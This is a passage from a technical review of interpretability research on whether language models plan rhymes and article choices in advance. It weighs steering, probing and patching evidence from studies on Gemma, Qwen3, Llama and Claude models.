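The unsteered rate is a sensible point of comparison because models differ in how well they rhyme. Larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models did better than their base versions. A model that often misses the rhyme it was asked for will probably miss an inserted one too.

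In 21 of the 23 models, steering a single token produced the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the original one. It did so much less often in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the worst at rhyming. This does not necessarily mean that these two models plan less, because their steering vectors may have been worse. Maar and colleagues found that weaker models needed more example lines to yield an effective vector, while the most capable ones needed only a few examples or even a single pair.

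These are best-case rates, because for each model and pair of families, Maar and colleagues tried all layers and both token positions and kept the combination that steered best. With 1,000 couplets per condition, picking the maximum should inflate the rate only slightly. But a high rate shows only that steering can change the rhyme at some layer and token position, not at every one where a probe might find it.

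The results barely changed when the test used only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model. This is evidence against the mundane explanation that the steering vector just swaps one final token for another, which might happen if all words in a rhyme family ended in the same token. Between half and three quarters of the rhyming words were also single tokens, depending on the model family.

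A harder problem is that steering on the last word of the first line may change the model's record of that word, so that "brick" now sounds like "pain". The model could then look up the altered sound when the rhyme is due. Steering at this position worked in all 23 models, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break avoids the problem, but in this study it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui, who used steering to cross-check their patches, likewise found that it worked at the line break in Gemma-3-27B but only at the last word in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

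### Steering with a probe's own weights

Maar and colleagues also tried two other sources for the vector, including a probe. They trained a classifier to recognise rhyme families from activations, subtracted its weights for "-ick" from its weights for "-ore", and added 400 times the difference at the line break in layer 27 of Gemma2 9B. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", the four completions they show end in "core", "core", "yore" and "lore". This tests a readout unusually directly, because the direction that the probe uses to recognise the rhyme also changes it. Four examples are too few to estimate a rate, and the large multiplier suggests that the probe's weights had to be amplified heavily.

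The other source was a sparse autoencoder, which is related to the transcoder and rebuilds an activation from a large set of features, most of them inactive at any time. One feature in Gemma2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night", and another to words that rhyme with "deep". Maar and colleagues added the difference between them at the line break after a line ending in "softly weep". Of 1,000 completions, 832 then used the "-ight" rhyme.

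The "night" feature that Maar and colleagues used to insert the rhyme is also active at that line break when the model runs normally. In a sample of 100 couplets with "-ight" rhymes, it was active at the line break after the first line but not at the one after the second, where no rhyme is due. This makes it less likely that the intervention works only by forcing the network into a state it would never otherwise reach.

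### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Information about an inserted rhyme has to get from the line break to the later words that depend on it. To find out how, Maar and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the line break in layer 27 and looked for points around the middle of the second line where steering had sharply changed the model's predictions. One such point comes after "And stood for years, enduring". Without steering, the model is more likely to continue with "every trick", which rhymes with "brick". When steered towards "-ain", it is more likely to continue with "sun and rain".

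They measured the preference with logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The logit difference is the score of the first token of the steered completion minus that of the unsteered one, so a positive value favours the steered completion. They then ran the model without the steering vector and patched in the outputs that two attention heads had produced under steering. The heads are L30H3 (layer 30, head 3) and L31H15. The share of the steering effect that the patch recovers is

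(patched − unsteered) / (steered − unsteered)

For the "brick" couplet this gives (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%. The four couplets they analysed came out as follows:

| Unsteered completion | Steered completion | Unsteered | Two heads patched | Steered | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick | sun and rain | −2.6 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| in vain | quite sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
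| where … sing | bathed in … light | −14.5 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| day and the night | the ages they sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

Two heads account for most of the effect in each case. In the last couplet, however, the difference is still negative after patching, so the two heads alone would not be enough to make the new completion more likely than the original. The rest of the effect must come through other parts of the model.

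Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break after it. What they copy affects the prediction only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the copied information into specific words, and patching those MLPs recovers almost all of the steering effect.

This is better evidence than a target rate alone because it traces how the inserted content reaches the output. But it comes from four couplets from one model, and Maar and colleagues chose positions where steering had a large effect. The patches also use steered outputs, so they show how an inserted rhyme reaches the output. The model's own rhyme might rely more on other heads.

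Maar and colleagues also tested Gemma3 27B without steering, and the results support the same general picture. The model could no longer rhyme well when they blocked later tokens from attending to both the last word and the line break, but it still could when they blocked only one of the two. Each position can apparently substitute for the other, much like the two inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.4 in the toy network.

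### A sound or a particular word?

A model steered towards "-ight" can still end on "night", "light" or "bright". Lindsey and colleagues' result was more specific because they inserted one word. Maar and colleagues tried to reproduce this specificity by steering between "night" and "light", which rhyme.

Maar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 20 couplets for each target word, with first lines meant to suggest that word as the ending. They sampled 500 second lines for each first line and kept only the first lines that led to the intended word at least 80% of the time. They built the steering vector from the handful that remained for each word, then tested it at the line break after a new first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than it could change the probability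 of a rhyme family.

They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak. A steering vector averaged over a few lines is a cruder tool than a feature from a 30-million-feature transcoder, and a single test line is little evidence of how a model writes poems in general. Gemma may also select the rhyme sound at the line break and the word later, once the line's subject is clearer.

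A newer experiment did swap one rhyme word for another within the same family. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the directions in an activation that make a model likely to say a given word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation at position t alters the final-layer activation at t and every later position t′, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

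J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The weight matrix U converts the final activation into scores for words, so each row of UJ_ℓ gives a direction in layer ℓ for one word. Averaging over many prompts keeps the model's general tendency to say the word and removes effects specific to any one prompt.

In the couplet experiment, the first line was "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line the lens showed "fight", and the model went on to write "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers then exchanged the directions for "fight" and "light". They put the two directions side by side in a table V, calculated how much of each the activation contained (c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V), swapped the two amounts to get c′, and wrote the change back:

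h ← h + V(c′ − c)

The intervention changed the activation only along those two directions. The model then gave "morning" a higher probability than "coming" as the next word, and its output ended with "morning light".

The swap was applied at every token position, including the one just before the rhyme, so it could have changed "fight" to "light" simply by making "light" more likely as the next word. The change from "coming" to "morning" is harder to explain this way, because neither "fight" nor "light" was the next word at that point, but this evidence comes from only one couplet.

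The paper's larger test also concerns a word that the model is about to say. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the soccer and rugby directions, it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, they chose replacements that had not been among the model's ten most probable answers, and the swap moved the replacement into the top five in 88% of trials. The researchers acknowledge that the high rate is partly a result of their method, because they derived the directions from effects on the output.

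A follow-up avoids most of that circularity by computing each concept's vector differently, as the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. The researchers split this vector into a part that a few lens directions could reproduce and a remainder, then scaled both to the same size. Swapping the lens part put the replacement in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, even though the remainder held about 93% of the vector's variance. A probe trained to recognise "soccer" could therefore score well by using the remainder, even though the model's answer depended mostly on the lens part. These tests used a prompt where the model was about to name the word, so they provide little evidence about plans made a line in advance.

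### A partial replication in two small models

Other researchers can now replicate the original experiment more closely, using transcoders trained and shared for open models. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, used public cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean a pattern in which a network commits to an output early, attention heads maintain the commitment, and no later layer corrects it.

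Gemma 2 2B never rhymed when given only one line, but it rhymed 78% of the time after a complete couplet. Jacopin therefore used four-line prompts that left only the last word for the model to write. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth reads "And found a hidden passage", without its final rhyming word. He suppressed the features for "-out" words, injected a feature for "around", and repeated this at each of the prompt's 31 positions. The probability of "around" was 0.457 when he intervened at the last position and about 0.00000005 at every other position.

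He ran the same sweep over many pairs of a prompt and a replacement rhyme:

| Model and transcoder size | Pairs | Largest effect at the last token | Injected word reached a probability of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 136 | 95 (70%) | 9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 264 | 164 (62%) | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | 47 | 40 (85%) | 4 |

The effect is concentrated at one position, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it is usually tiny. The injected word had a probability of at least 10% in only 29 of the 447 pairs. Jacopin's comparison makes the results look closer to Haiku's than they are, because it sets Haiku's 70% success rate beside 52% for Gemma and 78% for Llama, which are the injected word's probability in a single favourable pair.

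The position where the intervention worked is a bigger problem. In Haiku it was the line break, several words before the rhyme, but in Jacopin's prompts it was the last token before the rhyme. Jacopin also selected features whose output directions were closest to the vectors for particular words. If a researcher adds a direction that favours "around" where the model is choosing its next word, "around" will become more likely whether or not the model plans. We would expect a sharp peak at the last token from a model that improvises its rhymes.

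Jacopin's evidence that the commitment cannot be reversed has a similar weakness. While injecting "around" from layer 22 onwards, he added a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 0.457 to 0.509, and "back" stayed close to zero. But because "around" was still being injected in those layers, the test set one intervention against another. It didn't show that a word the model had selected without intervention would also resist being changed.

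He also looked for attention heads that carry the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the largest change was in head 5 of layer 21, whose attention to the position he had altered fell from 0.316 to 0.270. This result comes from a single prompt, and unlike Maar and colleagues, he didn't patch the head's output to see whether the rhyme changed.

In July 2026 Jacopin corrected the paper's main claim. In the revised version, he says that the intervention's effect is concentrated at one position, as Lindsey and colleagues found, but not at the same position. He had since repeated the intervention at the line break, where it had no effect on the rhyme in either model.

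## Is the rhyme read from the place where a probe finds it?

Lindsey and colleagues could change Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyme by intervening at the line break, but Jacopin could not do so in two small open models. Neither trained a probe there, so their results don't show whether a model uses the rhyme information a probe can decode at that position. Ma and Rui probed and patched the same positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Patching the line break reliably changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, although probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in other models too.

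### What the probes found

Ma and Rui scored their probes in two ways. Top-5 accuracy is the share of couplets in which the probe's five best guesses included the word the model went on to write. Rhyme accuracy also counts a different word with the right sound, according to a pronouncing dictionary.

The rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break. The couplet probe at the line break did far better than the eight-step probes on the Pile, which did no better than guessing from word frequency at any layer on about 21,000 test tokens. So the couplet probe's success doesn't reflect a general ability to decode tokens eight steps ahead from activations. But the two tasks aren't fully comparable, because the last word of the first line narrows down the rhyme word, and ordinary text seldom has an equivalent clue.

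Probes at the last word and the line break also did much better than probes on the words of the second line. Ma and Rui compared models by subtracting the accuracy at the first word of the second line from the accuracy at the line break, using the layer where this gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. It was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but the 95% confidence intervals included zero in versions with up to 8 billion parameters. Choosing the best layer pushes every gap upwards, which makes the absence of a clear gap in these smaller models more convincing.

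Ma and Rui point out that this signal could be passive, like the copy with weight zero in the toy network.

### Patching the same positions

Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines for patching, with the endings doom/dread, bliss/joy, dark/night, grief/pain and fright/fear. With 20 completions per pair, they had 100 for each combination of layer and position. The prompts in their appendix also include the opening of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the model only had to write the rest of the line.

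They patched one layer at a time and, in a separate test, all layers at once. The target rates for all layers, in per cent with 95% intervals, were these:

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 [0, 5] | 7 [3, 14] |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 [9, 23] | 2 [1, 7] |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 [33, 52] | 7 [3, 14] |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 [43, 62] | 2 [1, 7] |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 [53, 72] | 7 [3, 14] |
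| Qwen3 32B | 76 [67, 83] | 1 [0, 5] |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 [28, 47] | 1 [0, 5] |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 [69, 85] | 0 [0, 4] |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 [83, 94] | 0 [0, 4] |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 [77, 91] | 67 [57, 75] |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 [49, 68] | 2 [1, 7] |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 [79, 92] | 0 [0, 4] |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 [70, 86] | 0 [0, 4] |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 [66, 82] | 2 [1, 7] |

The single-layer patches show the same split. In Gemma-3-27B, the target rate at the line break peaked at 0.63 [0.48, 0.78] in layer 33. In every other model, the upper end of the interval for the peak was at most 0.21. Patching the last word worked in most models, and the target rate peaked between 0.48 and 0.91 in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with at least 3 billion parameters.

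According to the caption of Ma and Rui's table, Gemma-3-27B is the only model whose line-break interval excludes zero, but the table shows other intervals that do, most clearly those of the three Qwen3 models at 7% [3, 14]. These rates may still be due to chance, because a model that rhymes badly will sometimes hit the target sound, and the table gives no rate for unpatched runs. In Qwen3 0.6B, patching the last word produced the target rhyme only 1% of the time, so the 7% at the line break is unlikely to mean that the model uses rhyme information from that position. In Qwen3 4B and 14B, which do respond to last-word patches, a small real effect is harder to rule out.

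The test also used only five pairs, and the rates for individual pairs in Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 at layer 33. Ma and Rui sensibly computed the single-layer intervals by resampling pairs instead of treating all 100 completions as independent, but this method fails when every count is zero. It gives Gemma-3 4B and 12B an interval of [0.00, 0.00], which understates the uncertainty. The 0.63 for Gemma-3-27B may also be too high because it is the best result from 62 layers. However, patching all layers at once required no choice of layer, and the resulting 67% is so far above the other models' rates that neither problem threatens the main result.

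In Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, real patches on the fright/fear pair produced target rates of 0.90 and 0.96, while the rates under the two control interventions stayed near zero, with upper bounds of at most 0.17. Ma and Rui ran these controls at the last word, so the results don't directly cover the line break. But patching Gemma-3-27B's comma, which sits between the last word and the line break, had almost no effect, so being near the end of the line isn't enough for a patch to work.

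Six models had a probe gap clearly above zero: all four Gemma-3 models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Only Gemma-3-27B also had a high target rate when Ma and Rui patched the line break.

### Five heads in Gemma-3-27B

In Gemma-3-27B, the effect of patching the last word drops sharply around layer 30, as the effect of patching the line break rises. Ma and Rui call this a handoff. Attention heads apparently copy the rhyme to the line break around that layer, so patches work at the last word before the copy and at the line break after it. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word still works in later layers, so later tokens must still be getting the rhyme from that position.

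Ma and Rui then looked for the heads that do the copying. Patching single heads at the line break in layers 27 to 45 had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each one attended from the line break to the last word. The top three put between 95% and 99% of their attention on that word, but patching all three together had almost no effect. Patching the top five raised the target rate to 46%. Two of those five heads are in layer 30 and three are in layer 28.

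With path patching, which changes only what the heads picked up from the last word, the same five heads reached 57%, or 90% of the 63% reached by replacing the whole activation at the best layer. The stricter method oddly gave the higher rate, but the gap between 46% and 57% may be sampling noise, since the two prompts differ only in their last word and the heads receive nearly the same inputs under both methods. Sampling noise is also why the interval for the 90% figure extends past 100%. Adding more heads didn't help, and the rate fell to 32% with fifteen.

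Random sets of heads and a control set based on the comma had zero effect throughout. Patching MLPs at the line break also had no effect (upper bound 4%). So the evidence that attention carries the rhyme to the line break is good, although it comes from the same five pairs as the other results.

### Steering at the line break

Ma and Rui's steering cross-check gave similar results with more data (ten rhyme sounds and 20 held-out lines per pair of sounds). At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, the target rate was between 0.85 and 0.95 from layer 30 to layer 40.

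Maar and colleagues could steer only two models from the line break, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This worked in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, though the effect was slightly weaker than when steering at the last word. Two teams have therefore independently found the effect in Gemma3 27B.

Size alone cannot explain which models respond, because Gemma2 9B does and the larger Gemma-3 12B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge the comma and the line break into one token, but this does not seem to explain the difference either, because the example lines that Maar and colleagues print do not end with a comma. Ma and Rui leave open why Gemma-3-27B differs from other models.

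Steering could produce a false difference between model families if the steering vectors differ in length. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated part of Maar and colleagues' experiment on three models and found vector lengths of 4.0 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama, 11.5 in a 3-billion-parameter one and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The fixed multiplier of 1.5 therefore pushes each model by a very different amount. This is a fair criticism of comparisons based on steering alone, but patching has no multiplier and also separates Gemma-3-27B from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, as steering does.

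### A changed plan or a changed input?

Interventions on the last word work almost everywhere, and Maar and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents its planned rhyme at that word. A sceptic can reply that the intervention only edits the prompt. Four of Ma and Rui's five examples of successful patches were in layers 0 to 2, where the network has done little more than look up the vector for the word. A model given the activation for "fear" there is, for most purposes, continuing a line that ends in "fear", so it would pass the test even if it improvised its rhymes instead of planning them.

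Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word of the first line also changes words in the middle of the second line, in ways that lead up to the new rhyme. A model that ignored the rhyme until the final word of the second line wouldn't do that. Hanna and Ameisen regard the rhyme features at the end of the first line as the best candidates for planning features in Qwen3, because they represent the sound the model is going to produce. When they swapped these features for those of another rhyme, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary rhyming. They count this as forward planning.

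But changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt could change the middle of the line as well. Such changes show that the model uses the rhyme sound before it is due, but not that the last word's activation contains a plan in addition to a record of the word. The two sides agree on most of the facts and differ partly on whether a stored input that governs a later output should be called a plan. For judging probes, the sceptic's point matters more in practice. Nobody doubted that the model uses the word it was given, and that use alone can let a readout at the last word pass a causal test.

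The same objection applies, less strongly, to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. The five heads copy from the last word, and the prompts in each pair differ only in that word. The heads may be copying only the sound of "fear" to the line break, two tokens later. This would still show where the model reads the rhyme, but it would not show that the model had already selected "appear" by then.

To show that a model has made a choice, an experiment has to find something that the input doesn't determine. The "rabbit" and "habit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are better evidence of this, because both words rhyme with "grab it" and suppressing one feature made the other word more likely. Maar and colleagues' "-ight" feature in Gemma2 9B is at least selective, since it is active at a line break only where a rhyme is still to come. Their similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to "-ight" words but isn't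 active at the line break after them, which is consistent with the small effect of steering there in that model.

### Does the rhyme flow around the line break?

A patch at the line break could fail even if the model uses the rhyme information there, because later tokens can still get the old rhyme directly from "fright". Maar and colleagues suggest that this is why steering at the line break is weaker than steering at the last word, even in the two Gemma models where line-break steering works. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, this direct route might hide a contribution from the line break.

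Their best evidence is the attention-blocking experiment. Gemma3 27B could still rhyme when attention to either the first line's last word or the line break was blocked, but not when both were blocked. The second line led up to its rhyme most reliably when both positions were available. The block presumably applied only to tokens in the second line. If it had also applied to the line break, the line break couldn't have copied the rhyme from the last word, and blocking the last word alone should have ruined the rhyme.

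Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma3 27B reads the rhyme at the line break in normal use or responds only when someone patches a new one in. With the last word blocked, the model still rhymed without a patch, so the line break must have supplied the model's own rhyme. This only partly answers the question, because blocking the last word is not normal use either.

The test also suggests that the "handoff" is incomplete. If the model relied only on the line break, blocking attention to it should have severely disrupted the rhyme. Attention weights add up to one, so blocking a token shifts attention to the others, and the model can apparently still use the last word as a backup.

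It is harder to tell whether the other models have a hidden backup at the line break. A target rate of zero is weaker evidence against one than it looks. If a patch raises a rhyme's probability tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, a researcher who draws 100 completions will probably see it once or not at all. Checking whether the original rhyme also becomes rarer is more informative, since a conflicting signal should disrupt that rhyme even when it is too weak to produce the target.

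Jacopin made this check in Gemma 2 2B. He used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, where a new couplet begins. He replaced the line-break activation at every layer with the one from the other poem and let the model write the fourth line:

| Outcome, out of 1,260 lines | Unpatched | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes with the inserted word | 4 | 11 |
| Rhymes with the original word | 357 | 384 |
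| Opens with the inserted word | 4 | 33 |

The rise from 4 to 11 could be chance (p = 0.12), and the experiment was large enough to detect a target rate of about 1.4%. Gemma 2 2B kept the original rhyme in only 28% of unpatched lines, so even a patch that redirected every rhyme could not have come near the rates in Gemma-3-27B. Still, the patch did not make the original rhyme less common. The line-break activations from the two poems did differ (cosine similarity 0.925, where 1 means the same direction), and the patch had a small but clear effect on the first word of the next line. Information about the last word at the line break affected the next token but had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

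Jacopin found the same short-range effect in a larger test, injecting a transcoder feature for "around" at the line break and suppressing the features for the natural rhyme. The fourth line then began with "around" in 703 of 720 cases. The number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but most of the increase came from lines that ended in "around" itself. Without those lines, the number rose from 17 to 23.

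There is also positive evidence that Qwen3 uses another route. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line and make the model attend back to the end of the first. Rhyme features appear in the second line only after this happens. Fetching the rhyme this late makes an early copy at the line break largely unnecessary, which fits the strong effect of last-word patches in the larger Qwen3 models that Ma and Rui tested.

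The failed patches are therefore evidence only that, in these models, the line break has little or no influence on the rhyme while the last word is intact. The models might still hold a copy of the rhyme at the line break that they would use if the last word were missing. Blocking attention to the last word in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B would test this, since a probe can decode the rhyme at the line break in both. Maar and colleagues ran their blocking experiment only on Gemma3 27B.

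## Do models choose earlier words to fit a planned word?

Backward planning requires the words before a rhyme to depend on it, but a patch can change the rhyme even if they don't. This dependence is hard to test in couplets because many lines can lead up to "night", and none of them has to contain any particular word. English articles are simpler to test because the noun's first sound decides between "a" and "an", and the model has to write the article before the noun. Hanna and Ameisen give a model the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant".

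A representation of "accountant" at "is" could cause the model to write that noun two tokens later without causing it to write "an" first. The model might then write "a accountant", because "a" is much more common than "an". The model could also write "an" for some other reason and then pick a noun that fits. To show backward planning, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the article changes.

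### Three agreement tasks

Hanna and Ameisen built three tasks in which a small word has to agree with a later one, and ran them on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters:

| Task | Example | Continuation | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | Someone who handles financial records is | an accountant | 353 "a", 105 "an" |
| is/are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is 1 | 360 |
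| el/la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el pulpo (the octopus) | 223 "el", 188 "la" |

A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the article items right, so Hanna and Ameisen measured recall separately for each form. Recall is the percentage of items requiring a form on which the model produced that form. Every model's recall of "a" was above 80%. The two smallest models never wrote "an", the 4B and 8B models sometimes did, and only the 14B model's recall of it exceeded 80%. On the verb task, all the models could produce "are", but the 4B model scored just below chance on "is", and recall was perfect from 8B upwards. In Spanish, recall of "la" rose with model size but never passed 60%.

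The small models failed even though they could work out the later word. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. The small models usually gave the right number after the wrong verb too, writing sentences like "there are 1 dog". After a wrong verb, the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to agree with it, for example by writing "1" after "is". Two words can therefore agree because the model fitted either one to the other, which is another reason to intervene instead of just counting correct articles.

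### Features for a noun not yet written

To find the plan, Hanna and Ameisen drew a graph of active transcoder features for each item, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Qwen3 14B, features for "accountant" activate features that promote words starting with "acc", and these activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen then wrote a rule to find planning features automatically. A feature qualifies if it is active at the last token of the prompt and either raises the score of the planned word (or its beginning) or has that word in 5 of the 10 texts that activate it most.

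They set these features to zero on the items a model got right, and multiplied them by five on the items it got wrong. Zeroing them lowered the probability of "an", and boosting them raised it sharply. On items that call for "a", neither change had much effect, although the models had about as many planning features active on those items.

A probe at "is" might recover "therapist" as accurately as "accountant", since features for both kinds of noun are present. But the model apparently uses these features to choose the article only when the noun requires "an", because it writes "a" by default. A causal test that measures the effect on the article could therefore find one for "accountant" and none for "therapist", even if the probe decodes both equally well.

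As a control, Hanna and Ameisen changed an equal number of random features that were active at the same token, and this did not improve the models' accuracy. But they did not match the random features for the strength of their effect on the activation, which makes the control somewhat weaker.

There is also a duller explanation for the result. A feature with activation z adds z·d to the MLP's output, where d is its output direction. Multiplying the feature by five therefore adds a further 4z·d. If u is the direction that the output step uses to score "an", the score changes by roughly

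4z(u · d)

before the final normalisation. If d happened to point partly along u, boosting "accountant" would favour "an" even if no later layer worked out which article the noun needs.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding all other features at their original values, which leaves only the direct effect. Zeroing the features then did less harm, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. The direct effect on the article's score therefore cannot explain the full result, and much of the influence must pass through later features.

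They also boosted the planning features in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This is further evidence against a direct effect on the article, but also suggests that the planning features influence the article mainly where the sentence already calls for one.

Another objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single word that spans two tokens. Hanna and Ameisen answer that this is much less plausible for "is 1", where the interventions also worked. The interventions had little effect in Spanish, probably because few planning features were active.

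A small test in Chinese gave better results. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and its noun, and the noun determines which one. In ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced one noun's features with another's and checked whether the measure word changed to match. It changed in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and up to 52% in larger ones. The direct effect alone changed it about half as often, so that effect explains a good part of the result.

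### What the mid-sized models lack

Hanna and Ameisen call the planning circuits in the 4B and 8B models nascent. These models had far fewer active planning features when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". The 14B model had many active in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either. Boosting helped the 4B and 8B models on items they had failed. Boosting multiplies activations by five, which has no effect on inactive features, so some planning features must have been active on those items. The connection from noun to article must also have worked once the features were strong enough.

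Evidence from other small models also suggests that the article rule is not the obstacle. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 1B, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. They trained a linear classifier on word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, to predict whether a word starts with a vowel sound. They trained it on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana". The classifier was then right on 129 of 132 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

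To test whether the models use this direction, they invented words. They sampled 500 artificial embeddings, removed the part along the direction d, and put back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z − (z · d)d + αd

The models had to translate Chinese sentences that each contained an invented word, with the translation starting "I saw". As α moved from the consonant average to the vowel average, the models' preference changed from "a" to "an", though the preference for "an" was weaker. The models had not seen these words in training, so they could not have memorised which article each one takes.

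Kim and Lee conclude that the model predicts the next word and uses its sound to choose the article. But in the invented-word test, the noun is already in the prompt, so the model only has to look it up, as it can with the rhyme word in a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen's models had to infer "accountant" from a description. The two results are consistent if small models can match an article to a noun but often haven't inferred the noun by the time they choose the article.

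### Changed lines that fit no better

An article is only one word away from its noun, so Hanna and Ameisen tested planning across a whole line. They had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics and let each model continue them with its most probable words. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% if a shared vowel counts as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page".

In these couplets, swapping the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. The rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them, so the swap may have left some of the old rhyme's features in place.

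The words in between changed as well. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the steered and original lines shared before they diverged. In the 8B and 14B models, steering made the lines diverge earlier than random sampling did. In the two smallest models, steering had no more effect than sampling.

But a line can change without becoming a better lead-in to its new rhyme. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered second lines, kept the first line in place, and had the model supply the ending:

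| Second line, without its last word | Steering during the ending | Rhyme counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Towards new rhyme | New | About equal to the next row |
| Steered | Towards new rhyme | New | About equal to the row above |
| Original | None | Original | Near 100% |
| Steered | None | Original | Near 60% |

If the model had built the steered line around the new rhyme, that line should have produced the new rhyme more often than the original line did. It did not, apart from a slight trend in that direction at 8B and 14B. Hanna and Ameisen had kept only couplets that already rhymed, so the 100% is close to guaranteed, and the gap between 100% and 60% does not show that the original line suits its own rhyme better.

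Qwen3 looks up the first line's rhyme only near the end of the second line, which helps explain the negative result. If the lookup usually happens this late, most of the second line cannot depend on the rhyme. On couplets that the models had always rhymed, multiplying the features that trigger the lookup by −5 cut the rhyming rate from 100% to below 20% in every model larger than 0.6B. Boosting these features near the start of the line made those models rhyme more than two words early.

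Whether the changed wording still counts as planning depends on the definition. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) look for a feature that encodes a future token and check that changing that feature alters the tokens in between. Their criterion does not require the altered tokens to suit the planned one, but Hanna and Ameisen's does. That requirement is sensible, because a strong intervention can change a line's wording for reasons other than planning.

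### A planned word in a story

In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular upcoming word instead of a sound. A feature for "night", for example, was active before the model wrote "in the night". The model might use such features to plan a short phrase even if it doesn't plan the whole line.

They tested these features on 100 openings from a collection of simple children's stories, setting them to 3, 5 or 7 times their original activations. An output had to contain the target word, stay coherent, and adapt the preceding words to it. In one case, the unsteered model wrote that a girl "saw a cat and started to follow it". When steered towards "night", it wrote that she "saw a cat in the night". Steering towards "dream" produced phrases such as "a recurring dream".

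Hanna and Ameisen judged adaptation by hand. Claude judged coherence, and it agreed with human labels on 80% of a sample of 100. Larger models adapted their wording more often, but even in the 14B model only about 10% of outputs met all three conditions. The successful examples also tend to be short, common phrases. A feature that promotes a familiar sequence such as "in the night" could produce them without any search for a suitable context, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest the mechanism may work this way.

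### Regenerating the last word without the first line

Maar and colleagues measured the fit between line and rhyme differently and reached a more positive conclusion. They took the second line a model had written for a couplet, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed both the word "trick" and the couplet's first line, which ended in "brick". The same model then had to complete the line with no sign that it belonged to a couplet. If the model still tends to produce an "-ick" word, the rest of the line must favour that rhyme.

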